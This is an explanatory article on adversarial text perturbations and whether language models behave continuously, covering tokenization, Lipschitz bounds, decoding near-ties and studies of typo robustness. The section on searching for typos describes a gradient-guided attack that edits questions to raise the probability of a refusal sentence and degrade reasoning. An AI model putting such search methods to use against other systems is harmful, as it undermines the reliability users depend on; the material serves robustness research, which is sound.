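# Adversarial text perturbations as evidence of discontinuity in language models

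## Small changes to a text, and why engineers care about continuity

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. A perturbation is a small edit to the input that is meant to leave the correct answer unchanged, such as a misspelling, a synonym, or a few extra characters at the end of a question. A perturbation is adversarial if someone searched for it because it changes the output. Security researchers treat these edits as attacks, but they can also be used to measure how far a model's output moves when its input changes by a small, known amount.

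Continuity means that small enough changes to an input cause only small changes to the output. Engineers rely on it whenever they test a system at a few points and trust it at the points in between. Whether a language model is continuous depends on which part of the model one examines and how one measures the distance between two texts. It also matters a good deal whether the edits are found by a search or made at random.

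### From text to answer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives pseudocode for them. The computation starts with a tokenizer, which cuts the text into tokens. A token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed, finite vocabulary, and each token has a number. Common words such as "is" often have their own token. The tokenizer splits rarer words into several tokens, and it can spell out any word because the vocabulary also includes single characters.

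Tokenization makes the size of an edit hard to judge by eye. In *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025), for example, "bury" becomes "b" and "ury", and "Ostriches" becomes "O", "str", "ich" and "es". A typo, such as "doctro" for "doctor" in *TokSuite* (2025), can also split a word that normally stays whole. *TokSuite*, which compares tokenizers, reports that those that store complete words tend to be more vulnerable to typos, because one wrong character can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. Changes of naming style in computer code can have a similar effect. In *TokDrift* (2025), Llama-3's tokenizer splits "_sortedLst" into three tokens but "_sorted_lst" into two, although a programmer would read both names as the same variable.

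The model then uses each token number to look up an embedding, the vector of real numbers that represents the token. In Phuong and Hutter's pseudocode, this means taking one column from a large matrix and adding a second vector for the token's position. An edit replaces one column with another, with no intermediate step between two tokens.

The layers above combine the vectors by attention. For each position the model computes a query vector, takes its inner product with a key vector for every position in the context, and converts the results into positive weights that sum to one. These weights determine a weighted average of a further set of vectors, the values, and the average carries information from the context into the current position. After the last layer the model produces one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities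 p:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The model outputs probabilities, and the program must choose from them to produce an answer. Under greedy decoding, the program takes the token with the highest probability, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it reaches a token that marks the end. Many chat systems instead draw the next token at random according to the probabilities, so the answer can change without any edit to the text. In a classification task, the program chooses among a few labels.

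### Continuity and the Lipschitz constant

We need a way to measure distance before we can call a change small. A metric is a distance that is zero only between identical things, is the same in both directions, and is never longer than the total distance of a detour through a third point. Given a metric on the inputs and another on the outputs, a function f is continuous at x if for every tolerance ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that every input within δ of x has an output within ε of f(x). The definition allows δ to be arbitrarily small, as long as it is positive.

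The Lipschitz constant supplies the missing number. It is the smallest K such that, for all inputs x and x′,

distance(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ K · distance(x, x′)

If K = 3, changing the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.3. Every function with a finite K is continuous, but some continuous functions, such as the exponential function, keep getting steeper and so have no finite K over all real numbers.

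Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012), in *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, illustrate both ideas with sorting. The distance between two lists of equal length is the largest difference between entries in the same position. Sorting 3.0, 1.0, 2.9 gives 1.0, 2.9, 3.0. Changing each entry by 0.1 can turn the original list into 2.9, 1.1, 3.0. The largest and middle entries have swapped places, so a sorting program will take different branches, but the result is 1.1, 2.9, 3.0, which differs from the first result by no more than 0.1 in any position. Sorting never increases the distance between two lists, so it has Lipschitz constant 1.

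If the list may hold only whole numbers, sorting is still continuous, but so is every other function on such lists. Two different lists of whole numbers are at least 1 apart. If δ = 1/2, the only list within δ of x is x itself, and its output is f(x), which is within any ε of itself. The same argument works for every function whose inputs keep a minimum distance from each other, as texts do. Even a program that assigned each possible text an answer in advance by rolling dice would be continuous. Since no function on texts can be discontinuous in the strict mathematical sense, proving that one is continuous establishes nothing about it.

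The Lipschitz constant is still informative for whole numbers. For example, if each entry of a list changes by at most one, each entry of the sorted list also changes by at most one. For texts, the useful question is likewise how much one of the smallest possible edits can change the output. Discontinuity, in the loose sense that suits texts, means that such an edit changes the output a lot. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that the easiest way to prove the bound for whole numbers is to treat the entries as real numbers, prove the bound for those, and then apply the result to whole numbers. This approach has a close parallel in work on language models.

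### Three maps inside one model

The parallel with language models lies in the embeddings. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) distinguishes a transformer that accepts tokens ("hard prompts") from the same network when it accepts any vectors ("soft prompts"), most of which correspond to no text. The soft version is a function on real numbers, so it is meaningful to ask whether it is strictly continuous.

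The map from embeddings to probabilities is continuous. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that the vector a transformer computes at its last token is a real-analytic function of the input embeddings. This means that near every point the function equals a convergent power series, which is a stronger property than having derivatives of every order. The proof works part by part, because sums, products, exponentials and quotients with non-zero denominators are analytic, and so are finite compositions of analytic functions. The theorem needs an analytic activation function, such as the widely used GELU, and a small positive constant that keeps one normalization step from dividing by zero. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) extends the argument to the output scores for inputs of a fixed length. *The Geometry of Reasoning*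 (2025) notes that with the older ReLU activation, which has a kink at zero, the map is still continuous and loses its derivative only on a negligible set of points.

None of this limits how steeply a model's output can change. According to *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026), self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over unrestricted inputs, and on inputs of bounded size its constant scales with the square root of the text's length. Some theorems about the continuity of transformers depend on conditions like this bound on input size.

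The map from text to probabilities uses the same formulas, but only at isolated points. A smooth surface passes through all of these points, but the embedding table fixes how far apart they lie, and the surface may rise steeply between two texts that a reader would consider similar. Nikolaou and colleagues also showed that if training starts from random parameters and proceeds by ordinary gradient descent, then with probability one no two different prompts produce exactly the same vector at the last token. Any edit is therefore expected to change something inside the model, and only the size of the change is a finding.

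The map from text to chosen answer behaves differently again, because it depends only on which answer scores highest. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.501 and "no" 0.499, shifting 0.002 from "yes" to "no" reverses the answer. A different edit might lower "yes" from 0.95 to 0.70 without changing the answer. In embedding space, this map has strict mathematical discontinuities at points where the two highest scores tie, but on texts it is discontinuous only in the loose sense that a small edit can change the answer.

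Differences in how a computer rounds numbers can change a language model's output even when the text stays the same. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on the same prompts in two common 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, which round differently. The model picks a different token when the change in rounding favors a rival by more than the top token's lead in score, or logit. The small model TinyLlama produced different outputs on 59 of 100 grade-school mathematics problems. In those 59 cases, the median margin between the top two logits was about 0.00001, and in 30 of them it was exactly zero. The median margin was about 5.9 in matched cases where the outputs agreed.

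Two later studies found the same pattern in speculative decoding, a method that speeds up generation by checking several draft tokens in one pass. *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) found that all 47 points where speculative decoding departed from ordinary greedy decoding were near ties, with a median gap of 0, compared with 3.0 over all positions. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) found exact ties at 39.2% of divergences, compared with 1.5% of all positions.

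Rounding errors are tiny, so they can reverse only near ties. A text edit can move the scores much further and overturn a wide lead. Any report of a changed answer should therefore include the margin before the edit, because a reversal from a score of 0.99 is strong evidence that the underlying function is steep, while one from 0.501 is weak evidence.

One changed token can also alter everything after it, since each token becomes input for the next. Of the 59 diverging TinyLlama outputs, 24 ended with different lengths. On the mathematics problems, Du and colleagues found that the change of number format changed whether the final answer was correct for 19% of prompts with a larger model, Qwen2.5-3B. On programming problems, the same model wrote token-for-token identical programs only 26.2% of the time, but 97.6% of the program pairs had the same outcome when run. Whether the model appears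 stable on code therefore depends on whether a study compares the text of the programs or their outcomes.

### Distance, neighbourhoods and sensitivity

Two measures of the distance between texts are common. Hamming distance applies to texts of equal length and counts the positions at which they differ. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. The two measures can differ widely. For example, "abcdef" and "bcdefa" have a Hamming distance of 6 but an edit distance of 2, because deleting the "a" from the start and inserting it at the end turns the first text into the second. The distance between "doctor" and "doctro" is 2 on both measures, although some versions of edit distance count a swap of adjacent letters as a single step. Researchers also apply both measures to words or tokens instead of characters.

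Under edit distance, the Lipschitz constant over the set of all texts equals the largest change in output that a single edit can cause. This is because any two texts at distance d are joined by a chain of d single edits. If no single edit changes the output by more than K, the whole chain changes it by at most K · d.

A low constant over all texts would be undesirable, however. "Is 7 prime?" and "Is 8 prime?" differ by one character and have opposite correct answers, so a good model's output has to jump between them. Neither distance measures meaning, so a perturbation has to leave the correct answer unchanged, and studies fix a neighbourhood, which is the finite set of texts reachable from a given text by the allowed edits. Whoever defines the neighbourhood has to argue that its members share a correct answer, which is easier for most misspellings than for synonyms.

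For the output, a standard distance between two probability distributions p and q is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences |p_i − q_i| over all outcomes. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Write D for this distance, N(x) for the neighbourhood of text x, and p(·|x) for the model's output distribution on x. Worst-case sensitivity is the largest change over the whole neighbourhood:

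S_max(x) = max { D(p(·|x), p(·|x′)) : x′ in N(x) }

Average-case sensitivity is the expected change when the edited text comes from a stated probability distribution Π on the neighbourhood:

S_avg(x) = E [ D(p(·|x), p(·|x′)) ], with x′ drawn from Π

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, give both definitions in slightly more general form. They prefer the average for practical work because it describes typical behaviour and sampling can estimate it. An average never exceeds the maximum, so a measured average gives only a lower bound on the worst case.

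The distribution Π has to be explicit because the result depends on it. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) gives a well-specified example. Its procedure lists the tokens in a question that contain a changeable letter, draws the number of typos from a binomial distribution, and in each selected token either replaces one random letter with a neighbour on the keyboard or doubles it. An "a" can become q, w, s, z, x or aa. The procedure never swaps adjacent letters, so "doctro" has probability zero, and an average over these typos doesn't measure its effect.

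Worst-case sensitivity can be much higher than average-case sensitivity. If each character in a 100-character text can be replaced by any of 94 others, there are 100 × 94 = 9,400 texts at Hamming distance 1. If one of them changes the model's output completely (D = 1) and the other 9,399 don't change it at all, the worst-case sensitivity is 1, the highest possible value. The average-case sensitivity under uniform choice is 1/9,400, or about 0.0001. A tester who tried 1,000 random substitutions would have about a 10% chance of finding the one that changes the output.

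At this size the tester could try all 9,400 variants. Two substitutions in the same text give about 43.7 million. If twenty words in a text have five acceptable synonyms each, each of those words can stay or change in five ways, which makes 6^20, or about 3.7 × 10^15, versions including the original. Only 100 of these differ from the original in a single word. A computer that ran a thousand versions per second would need more than 100,000 years to run them all.

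For large neighbourhoods, nobody computes the worst case directly. A search for damaging edits gives a lower bound, because the worst edit is at least as bad as the worst one found. An experimenter can measure what the search contributed by comparing its edits with a matched random control, meaning random edits of the same kind, number and position. An upper bound needs a mathematical argument, such as a certificate, which guarantees that no edit in a stated neighbourhood changes the output, including edits no one has tested.

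### What continuity gives an engineer

*Proving Programs Continuous*, a short commentary that accompanied the paper by Chaudhuri and colleagues, notes that if a square-root program gives the right result for 10, 100 and 1,000, testers assume it also works for the values in between. This doesn't follow logically, because the program could contain a special case for 537.

With a Lipschitz constant, engineers can calculate how far a test result extends to nearby texts. Suppose a model gives the right answer on a tested text, with a lead of m in probability over the runner-up, and each smallest possible edit moves the output distribution by at most K in total variation. The leader can lose at most K per edit and the runner-up can gain at most K, so the lead shrinks by at most 2K per edit. The right answer therefore remains the most probable for any text fewer than m/(2K) edits away. With a lead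 of 0.6, one successful test covers every variant up to two edits away if K = 0.1, but only the tested text if K = 0.5.

Continuity matters for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Testers can estimate how often a system fails by drawing inputs at random from its operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs it receives in use. That estimate doesn't require continuity, though Littlewood and Strigini, in their work on validating software, argued that feasible amounts of testing cannot establish very low failure rates. But to draw a conclusion about a particular untested input, engineers need some link between it and the inputs they tested.

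In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), the software engineer David Parnas argued that small changes to the input of ordinary software need not produce small changes in its output. Parnas had long experience of military aircraft programs and had just resigned from a panel on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. He compared software with the products of older engineering disciplines. Analog systems are described by continuous functions, and such a system, he wrote, "can contain no hidden surprises" as long as its components stay within their normal operating range. A digital system with few states is not continuous, but engineers can test every state. Computer hardware has very many states, but it is built from many copies of small circuits that engineers can check exhaustively. Software also has an enormous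 number of states, but it lacks this repetition. Parnas concluded that the functions describing software are not continuous, and that this is a fundamental difference that better technology would not remove.

He took continuity to mean that small changes in input always cause correspondingly small changes in output. This is stronger than the mathematical definition and closer to the Lipschitz property with a modest constant. The exponential function, for example, is continuous but can still turn a small error into a very large one.

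Chaudhuri and colleagues answered Parnas directly, arguing that a program can branch and still be continuous. People usually think programs are discontinuous because a branch does one thing if a condition holds and another if it does not, and a tiny change in input can flip the condition. But the absolute value function also has a branch, returning x on one side of zero and −x on the other, and it is continuous because the two pieces agree where they meet. Chaudhuri and colleagues built a largely automatic method that checks for such agreement and used it on everyday algorithms, including sorting. They conceded that complete software systems are rarely continuous, and offered the method for finding the modules that are.

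Their treatment of shortest paths is the closest to the situation in a language model. Suppose two routes to a town measure 10.0 and 10.1 kilometres. If the first becomes 0.2 kilometres longer, the shortest distance rises by only 0.1 kilometres, but the recommended route changes completely. The length of the best route has a finite Lipschitz constant, while the route itself has none. In much the same way, a small change in a language model's probabilities can change its chosen answer when two tokens are nearly tied. A program can also be continuous in one input and not in another. In the problem of packing the most valuable items within a budget, the achievable total changes only slightly when the items' values change slightly, but a slight rise in one item's cost can force it out of the selection.

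An older reply to the claim about software is more general but less useful to engineers. Demillo and Lipton (1991), in *Defining software by continuous, smooth functions*, treated a program as a rule for moving between discrete states. They proved that for every program there is a smooth function on the real numbers that agrees with it on all legal states and is no more complex. Foo (1993), in *Comments on "Defining software by continuous smooth functions"*, accepted the proof and reconciled it with a referee's objection that software is discontinuous in another sense, because small changes to the code can cause large changes in behaviour. A transformer is a working example of Demillo and Lipton's theorem, since it is a smooth function of embeddings that agrees with the language model on every legal text. But even a program full of special cases has such a function, so the function's existence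 cannot justify trusting a program on untested inputs.

According to *Proving Programs Continuous*, testing works in practice because programmers naturally strive toward continuity by preferring abstractions that people can understand, which seldom single out an arbitrary value such as 537. Nobody writes a language model's behaviour line by line. Training adjusts its parameters until the predictions fit a large body of text, and no designer inspects how the output changes when "doctor" becomes "doctro", so only measurement or proof can establish how large that change is.

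## Misspellings: edits chosen by search and ordinary typing errors

Misspellings make good perturbations because readers can usually recover the intended word easily, so the correct answer rarely changes. Some researchers search for the misspelling that most harms a model's performance on a particular input, which gives a lower bound on worst-case sensitivity. Others add errors at random and measure the average loss of accuracy. The two methods can give very different results on the same model.

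### Early results on translation and sentiment

In early experiments on machine translation, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) found that both artificial errors and natural ones, meaning misspellings people had really made, damaged the output (*Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*). A follow-up, *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), measured the damage in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap between a machine's translation and a human one. On German sentences with the maximum amount of natural misspelling, a system trained only on clean text scored 12.49. Adding random artificial errors to the training text raised the score to 23.34, recovering about half of the quality lost to the misspellings.

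These are averages over heavily misspelled text. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) tested single-character edits chosen by an adversary. The model tested was a version of BERT, an early transformer, that classified the sentiment of texts as positive or negative. One chosen edit per text lowered the model's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%.

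For about half of the texts that BERT had classified correctly, at least one single-character edit reversed its answer. This figure doesn't measure how rare such edits are, and a single random typo might almost never reverse the answer.

Pruthi and colleagues defended the classifier by putting a separate word-recognition model in front of it. They trained this model to recover words from random additions, deletions, swaps and keyboard mistakes, and it restored accuracy under attack to 75%. It worked better than off-the-shelf spell checkers, but a better word-recognition model did not always make the whole system more robust. *Robust Encodings* (2020) proposed another defence against adversarial typos.

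### Searching for typos that spoil reasoning

In *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used a search to choose typing errors for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The allowed errors were hitting a neighbouring key, doubling a letter, omitting a letter and typing an extra space. In one example, "year" becomes "yar" and "has" becomes "haas". The model then confuses the number of novels someone wrote this year with last year's number and gives a wrong final answer.

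A search needs a quantity that it can improve a little at each step, and a plain verdict of right or wrong doesn't provide one. Gan and colleagues used the probability of a fixed sentence, "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." If T is this sentence and Q′ is the edited question, the search tries to minimize

L(Q′) = −log p(T | Q′)

The search first uses the gradient of L to find the words that most influence L. Then it generates a batch of random typos in those words, runs the model on each edited question and keeps the question with the lowest L. The next round starts from that question, so after eight rounds the question contains eight typos. Other searches use gradients to choose arbitrary tokens, and their edits don't have to look like typos.

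The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. For the last three models, Gan and colleagues reused typos that the search had found on Mistral-7B.

| Model | No typos | 1 typo | 2 typos | 4 typos | 8 typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 15.1 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 27.3 | 21.8 | 19.7 | 14.7 | 10.6 |
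| Mistral-7B | 43.7 | 38.6 | 35.4 | 27.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 39.9 | 38.7 | 36.8 | 29.8 | 23.1 |
| Mixtral-8×7B (reused typos) | 68.5 | 66.7 | 62.8 | 57.9 | 53.4 |
| ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 (reused typos) | 72 | 68 | 66 | 62 | 58 |
| GPT-4 (reused typos) | 88 | 87 | 86 | 84 | 81 |

A single typo chosen by search lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by about 5 points, and eight lowered it by more than half. The worst typos may lower it considerably more, because the search tries only a sample of the possible typos and looks for those that raise the probability of a refusal, which is only a proxy for a wrong answer.

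Gan and colleagues also tested random typos from the same list of mistakes, which showed that most of the damage came from the choice of typos. On GSM8K, random typos lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 43.7% to 39.2%, while four typos chosen by search lowered it to 27.1%. Gemma-7B did about as well with random typos (40.3%) as with none (39.9%), but four searched typos lowered its accuracy to 29.8%.

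This control is only partly matched, because the random typos could fall on any word while the search concentrated on influential ones. The search also favoured extra spaces over the other three kinds of edit. The comparison can't separate the effect of changing an important word from the effect of finding an especially damaging typo for it.

GPT-4 lost only 1 point with one typo and 7 with eight, but the search had selected these typos for their effect on Mistral-7B. A search on GPT-4 itself might have found more damaging ones. Gan and colleagues concluded that typos have a negligible influence on models with humanlike comprehension, but later experiments found substantial losses in stronger models, even with random typos.

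### Random errors on recent models

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered 10% of the words in each prompt, at one randomly chosen character per word. Keyboard errors replace a letter with an adjacent one on the keyboard, as in "expkains" for "explains". Swaps exchange two adjacent letters, as in "meltde" for "melted". The four benchmarks were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), PIQA (physical common sense), HellaSwag (choosing the best continuation of a text) and GSM8K. The open-weight models answered 1,000 questions from each benchmark in each of three repetitions, and OpenAI's models answered 100 from each. The table gives the average accuracy over the four benchmarks.

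| Model | No errors | Keyboard errors | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning | 0.908 | 0.815 | 0.858 |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 0.905 | 0.758 | 0.818 |
| GPT-4o | 0.878 | 0.798 | 0.818 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.869 | 0.732 | 0.702 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.696 | 0.550 | 0.539 |

GPT-5.4 had the highest accuracy on clean text but lost slightly more to keyboard errors than the older GPT-4o. Extended reasoning increased its loss from 9.3 points to 14.7. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model carries an early misreading through more steps of a long chain of reasoning instead of correcting it. The two GPT-5.4 results under keyboard errors differ by 5.7 points, which is about two standard errors with 400 questions per setting. Chance is an unlikely explanation, but one experiment can't rule it out.

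Some of these losses reflect changes to the problem itself rather than sensitivity to perturbations, because the errors could also fall on numbers, and swapping two digits usually changes the correct answer. Zhu and colleagues tested swapped characters in GSM8K problems that the four open-weight models had solved in their original form. When a swap hit a number, the models' answers became wrong in 77% of cases, compared with 33% when no number was hit. The 33% figure, which is still high, is the better guide to the effect of typos that leave the question intact.

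In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.5 on six multiple-choice benchmarks with typos added to the questions. They kept typos out of equations and mathematical expressions, but by default every other word had a 50% chance of receiving one. The typos lowered GPT-5's average accuracy from 73.97% to 64.65% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 78.64% to 74.36%. To check that the edits preserved the questions, they had GPT-5 judge 2,400 edited questions with the four riskiest kinds of edit, including typos. It found only five that had lost information needed for the answer, and its judgments agreed with human annotators' in 94% of cases.

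The main results in *Brittlebench* use a figure called the "drop", which needs some care. Romanou and colleagues sorted their perturbations into groups, and the word-level group contains six kinds: typos, deleted function words, spaces around punctuation, random runs of spaces, merged words and split words. If a₀ is the accuracy on clean text and a_j the accuracy under perturbation j, the drop for a group is

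drop = a₀ − min_j a_j

This figure is therefore the average effect of the most harmful kind of edit in the group. For GPT-5, that was typos, which caused a drop of 9.32 points. For Claude Opus 4.5, it was random runs of spaces, which caused a drop of 6.49 points, compared with 4.28 for typos.

The drop is higher than the average over all six kinds of edit, but it can be far smaller than the drop from choosing the worst edit for each question. Suppose a model answers both questions on a test correctly, but typos make it miss only the first and extra spaces make it miss only the second. Each kind of edit lowers accuracy by 50 points, so the drop is 50. Choosing the worse edit for each question would lower accuracy to zero.

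Romanou and colleagues also tested step-by-step reasoning, which slightly reduced the average loss of Claude Opus 4.5 across typos, deleted function words and extra spaces, from 2.79 points to 2.38. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, reasoning seemed to hurt GPT-5.4. Neither result supports relying on reasoning as a remedy for typos. GPT-5.4 is the newest model in any of these experiments, so they provide no direct evidence about models released in late 2026.

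### How much the kind of error matters

An average-case result depends on the distribution of the errors, and the random errors in these studies only roughly resemble those that people make. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built a more realistic generator called MulTypo for twelve languages. It alters longer words more often, because people make more typos in them, and never alters the first letter. It takes wrong letters from adjacent keys in the same row of that language's keyboard. It swaps two letters only if a touch typist would type them with different hands, since poor coordination between the hands causes many such swaps. It does not change numbers, whether written as digits or words.

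Volunteers and paid participants judged whether the resulting typos looked natural. In English, they accepted an average of 10 of 15 sentences, compared with 4.8 for random typos that ignored the keyboard layout.

Realistic typos, generated by MulTypo, usually hurt performance less than random ones. With typos in 10% of words, Gemma-3-4B solved 53.8% of the mathematics problems under MulTypo and 46.9% under random typos. With typos in 40% of words, the figures were 42.7% and 26.0%. In a second comparison, with Qwen3-4B, the difference was statistically significant at every typo rate for mathematics and reading comprehension. For translation it was significant only when 70% of words had typos, and for logical inference and general-knowledge questions it was never significant. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models have already seen many common human typos in their training data.

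They also inserted misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history. At the 10% rate, these lowered mathematics scores about as much as MulTypo did (53.3% solved), but at higher rates they lowered them considerably more. With 70% of words affected, Gemma-3-4B solved 16.4% of the problems with Wikipedia errors and 38.8% with MulTypo. The comparison is imperfect because the Wikipedia collection also includes edits that replace a word with one of a different meaning. Still, MulTypo may be milder than real errors when text is very noisy.

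The results also depended on the language and the model. At a 10% typo rate, Gemma's relative loss was 11.9% in Russian, while its English results improved slightly. The largest Gemma model lost 3.7% of its score and the smallest 9.9%, but among the Qwen models, the middle-sized one lost the most. An average-case figure for one language or typing style may therefore be a poor estimate for another, and a safety case would need figures for the errors and languages in the system's operational profile.

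### From a wrong letter to a wrong answer

Zhu and colleagues also studied how typos disrupt a model's internal processing. They call it fragmentation when a typo splits a familiar word into several unusual pieces, so that the model receives the pieces' embeddings instead of the word's own.

Attention to tokens from misspelled words leaves less for other tokens, and their value vectors carry wrong content to other positions. Zhu and colleagues found that with letters swapped in 10% of words, the share of attention going to these tokens ranged from 10% in Llama-3.1-8B to 31% in Qwen3.5-9B. In one GSM8K problem, keyboard errors lengthened the prompt from 48 tokens to 63, and the tokens from misspelled words took up 67% of the attention in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The model's answer changed from the correct 14 to 4, a number it had copied from the problem.

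Some of the loss might come from the longer prompt itself, so Zhu and colleagues compared typos with added words that left the original tokens intact. One version added fillers such as "um", and another added enough neutral words to match the length of the misspelled prompts. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on 500 GSM8K problems. Fragmentation is the number of new tokens the edit introduces, relative to the length of the clean prompt.

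| Version of the prompt | Average tokens | Fragmentation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 59 | 0.000 | 0.694 |
| Fillers | 63 | 0.010 | 0.686 |
| Neutral words, matched in length | 62 | 0.010 | 0.662 |
| Keyboard errors | 62 | 0.080 | 0.642 |
| Swapped letters | 62 | 0.079 | 0.682 |

Accuracy was 2 points lower with keyboard errors than with neutral words of the same total length, a difference of only 10 problems out of 500. Fragmentation could explain this drop, but it doesn't explain the result for swapped letters. They caused as much fragmentation as keyboard errors, yet accuracy was higher with them than with neutral words.

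The control is also weak evidence about the cause because it barely reproduces the damage it was meant to explain. Swapping letters at the same rate lowered this model's accuracy on GSM8K from 0.698 to 0.420 in the main experiment, but by only about 1 percentage point in the control.

A statistical analysis of 4,160 cases gave clearer results. Each increase of one standard deviation in fragmentation was associated with nearly double the odds that a correct answer would become wrong, and the association grew stronger after adjusting for length. However, the analysis pooled prompts with errors in 5% to 30% of their words. Prompts with more errors are more fragmented and harder to read, so the number of errors may explain part of the association.

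The amount of fragmentation can't be the whole explanation. Zhu and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B problems with the kinds of character confusion that occur when software reads scanned text. These errors caused more fragmentation than swapped letters (0.061 compared with 0.048), but they lowered accuracy on GSM8K only from 0.95 to 0.91, while swapped letters lowered it to 0.79. The researchers infer that fragmentation does the most harm when the pieces are unfamiliar to the model.

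In the most direct test, Zhu and colleagues restored parts of the model's computation on the clean text. They ran each of four models on 100 GSM8K problems, with and without swapped letters. They then reran the misspelled problems with the attention scores from the clean run, the clean embeddings, or both, and measured what share of the lost accuracy was recovered.

In Llama-3.1-8B, clean embeddings alone recovered 56% of the lost accuracy. Clean attention alone lowered accuracy further, by 41% of the original loss, but the two together recovered 71%. Clean attention alone also lowered accuracy in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, although the Mistral result could be due to chance. The two together recovered 54% of the loss in Mistral and 45% in Gemma. Qwen3.5-9B had lost only 14 points, so its percentages were too uncertain to interpret.

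Zhu and colleagues conclude that wrong content and misplaced attention jointly cause the damage. Directing attention to the right position helps little if that position holds the wrong content. The intervals around these figures are wide, and some of the swaps changed numbers. In those problems, clean embeddings also restored the original number, which attention alone could not do.

On this account, the abrupt step occurs at the embedding lookup, where a typo replaces whole vectors at once. When Zhu and colleagues restored the original tokens, all four models necessarily returned to their clean accuracy, because the input was again the original text.

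Correcting the errors is much harder without access to the original text. A spell checker recovered 30% of the accuracy that Llama-3.1-8B lost to keyboard errors on BoolQ, but it reduced accuracy further when letters had been swapped, because it often chose the wrong dictionary word. A spell checker also cannot tell that "48" should have been "84". When the model rewrote the text before answering, its accuracy on BoolQ fell from 0.73 to 0.13 because it changed parts of the passage that the question depended on.

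### Gradual averages and abrupt flips

Average accuracy usually declines gradually as typos accumulate. Across the four open-weight models that Zhu and colleagues tested, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 0.62 with keyboard errors in 5% of words to 0.19 with errors in 30%. Under greedy decoding, a model gives one answer to each text, and each answer in these tests is either right or wrong, so any fall in accuracy consists entirely of answers that flipped. A gradual decline in the average is therefore not evidence that individual answers get worse gradually.

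Suppose a model solves 100 problems, and its answer to each flips abruptly from right to wrong after a certain number of typos. If five answers flip at the first typo, five more at the second, and so on, accuracy falls by 5 points per typo. The curve would look the same if the probability of a correct answer fell by 0.05 per typo on every problem and answers were sampled from the model's probabilities. Only results for individual problems can distinguish the two cases, and they need to include the margin before the edit so that readers can separate out near ties.

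Average accuracy can also hide flips that cancel each other. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a software library of 68 perturbations and previews some results on multiple-choice science questions. Swapping commonly confused words, such as "their" and "there", barely changed any model's accuracy, but it changed about fifty of each model's answers, correcting some and spoiling others. Zhu and colleagues also found that typing errors appeared to help GPT-4o. When it had to answer 100 GSM8K problems without writing out its reasoning, it solved 42 in their original form and 50 with keyboard errors.

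Romanou and colleagues measured this instability directly by splitting the variance of a model's results into two parts. Let Y be 1 if the model answers a question correctly under a given perturbation and 0 if it doesn't. With D for the question and P for the perturbation,

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The first term is large if the model reliably gets some questions right and others wrong. The second is large if the model gets the same question right under some perturbations and wrong under others. If q_i is the fraction of perturbations under which the model answers question i correctly, the second term is the average of q_i(1 − q_i). It is zero if the choice of perturbation never changes whether an answer is right, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if the model answers every question correctly under exactly half of the perturbations.

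Romanou and colleagues define a model's brittleness as the second term divided by the total variance. This ratio was roughly half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These figures cover all their perturbations, including paraphrases and added quotation marks. Each model answered each version only once, so some of the apparent instability may be random variation between runs. Romanou and colleagues therefore treat the second term as an upper bound on the effect of the edits.

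The ratio also depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose a model takes two tests, and on each it answers 20% of the questions correctly under exactly half of the perturbations, so that the second term is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 in both. On the first test, the model always gets the other 80% right. Its average accuracy is 0.9, the total variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and brittleness is 56%. On the second, it always gets 50% right and 30% wrong. Its average accuracy is 0.6, the total variance is 0.24, and brittleness is 21%. The same amount of instability produces a much higher brittleness on the easier test. Romanou and colleagues give a similar explanation for the high brittleness of two of their benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA, on which many models have reached similar levels of competence.

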